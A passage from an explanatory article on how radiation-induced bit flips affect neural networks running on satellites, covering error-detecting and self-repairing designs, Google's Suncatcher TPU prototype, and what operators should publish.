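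RECON's fast mode still gives no warning when an output is wrong. This is acceptable for a land-cover map, but a satellite about to manoeuvre should use the triplicated version whatever the radiation level. RECON allows this because it can also switch modes based on the importance of the mission phase.

### Repairing an accelerator in milliseconds

RePAIR, the design by Cora and colleagues, detects errors with checksums and repairs the accelerator. When a matrix multiplication fails its check, the accelerator alerts a small processor with triplicated circuits. The processor rewrites the accelerator's region of the FPGA and repeats the failed multiplication. Earlier results survive because they are in ECC-protected buffers outside that region.

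Rewriting the region took 10.5 milliseconds on one FPGA and 13.8 on another, while reloading the whole chip took about 13 to 15 seconds. A satellite in low orbit travels about 100 metres in 14 milliseconds and about 100 kilometres in 13 seconds. The shorter delay might not affect navigation software, but the longer one could leave a long gap in its position estimates.

Cora and colleagues injected 20,000 faults one at a time into the FPGA's configuration, and RePAIR detected about 94 per cent of the resulting errors. These errors included changes in the scores that left the predicted class correct.

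RePAIR did worse when flips accumulated in further tests on the accelerator, where the team kept adding flips until something went wrong. RePAIR detected and repaired the error in 71 to 76 per cent of the runs. In 19 to 22 per cent, the network's output changed without an alarm. In the remaining runs, the accelerator stopped responding or needed a full reload. Harmless flips would also accumulate in orbit unless the satellite scrubbed the configuration, so RePAIR would benefit from a scrubber.

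The team's lifetime estimates cover only heavy ions, because it had no proton data for these chips. Cora and colleagues call the estimates an optimistic upper bound, since protons cause most upsets in low orbit. The team also injected faults only into the configuration memory. The satellite still needs a separate check on its stored weights, because RePAIR's checksums do not cover them.

### A network that repairs its own weights

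Ma and Bloom's method, presented in October 2026, repairs weights without a stored copy. During training, it pushes each row of weights towards a smooth pattern that a combination of 32 cosine waves can closely reproduce. When the network runs, the software calculates this pattern for each row and replaces any weights that lie far from it with estimates based on the rest of the row. It repairs activations in the same way.

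In simulations on six small networks, the method let the memory accumulate a median of 2.04 times as many flipped bits before the network's error rose by 5 per cent. With ordinary ECC, the figure was 1.62 times. For a 50 per cent rise in error, the figures were 1.96 with the method and 1.07 with ordinary ECC.

These results assume that one strike in three flips several neighbouring bits. When Ma and Bloom reduced this to one in ten, ECC did better even at the 5 per cent limit. ECC also did better when few bits had flipped, as is usual on a satellite. Even the most fragile of the six networks needed 0.06 per cent of its bits to flip before its error rose by 5 per cent. In the example network, that is about 126,000 flips, which would take 170 years at 2 upsets a day. A satellite that reloads its weights every day would stay far below that number.

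The repairs also take a lot of computation. Checking every weight before every inference multiplies the arithmetic for a single input by about 130. If the software repairs the weights once every 256 inferences and saves the result, the factor falls to 2.5. Ma and Bloom did not test repeated saving. It could introduce new errors, because saving an unnecessary repair would alter good weights, and in one test the software flagged 9 per cent of undamaged rows at the chosen settings.

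Training for repair made the networks slightly less accurate when there were no faults. The median increase in error was 0.3 per cent, but one network's error rose by 11.8 per cent. Engineers also have to train the network this way from the start. If a satellite has a safe copy of the network's weights, reloading them is simpler and restores the exact values.

### Google's TPUs in orbit

Project Suncatcher could show how well Google's beam test predicts errors in orbit. Its prototype satellite launched on 1 October 2026 (Beals, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*, 2026). On 30 October, *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) reported the first AI response from a data-centre TPU in orbit, a haiku by the language model Gemma 4.

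The haiku that Gemma 4 wrote in orbit could have been worded many ways, so a reader could not tell whether a flipped bit had changed a word. A better test would turn off random sampling and compare each token with the same model's output on the ground. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*, the radiation tests were still to come on 1 November. No results appear to have come out by early December.

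The satellite may take a long time to produce useful results. It generates up to 1 kilowatt, enough to run only one of its four TPUs at a time, for about 20 minutes. If its chips and shielding are similar, the beam test's rate of 8.8 silent errors a year implies about a 1 in 3,000 chance of a silent error in each 20-minute session. Google would need about 9,000 sessions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. At 15 sessions a day, or about one per orbit, this would take 20 months.

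### Other networks in orbit

Neural networks have been running on satellites for years. *AI Infrastructure in Space* cites ESA's Φ-sat-1, which used one to discard cloudy pictures. The paper's own flight evidence is mainly about keeping AI services running. Telemetry from the satellite BUPT-1 shows that heat and energy supply limit its computing, and in another case study, overheating interrupted a model that processes images and text.

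A pause for cooling is a convenient time to reload the weights. But if the satellite saves a language model's intermediate results before the pause and restores them afterwards, it may also restore a silent error. The saved state needs a hash to detect later damage, and the satellite should discard it if a check shows that the network was already faulty at the time of the save.

### What operators should publish

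Outside researchers could compare a network's flight record with its beam test if operators published:

- The exact chip, memory, software version and number format, with the orbit and the shielding around the chip.
- The time the chip was powered and the time it was computing, as separate totals, with the satellite's position.
- Readings from a particle or dose sensor near the computer.
- The number of test inputs with known answers, and how many gave changed scores or a changed class.
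- All corrected and uncorrected memory errors, with their addresses. Google would need to remove the reporting threshold in its TPUs' firmware.
- Every hash mismatch, with the time since the last successful check.
- The first and last wrong answer from each fault, and the repair that ended it.
- Separate counts of crashes, hangs, automatic resets and resets by operators.
- Any gaps in the logs.

The satellite should save the scores and the damaged data before a repair, because a reload destroys the evidence, as it did in the Zynq test.

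Even if the satellite reports no errors, its operating time determines which error rates can be ruled out. If Google ran 100 sessions of 20 minutes and found no silent errors, that would rule out only rates above about 790 a year, or 90 times the rate from the beam test.
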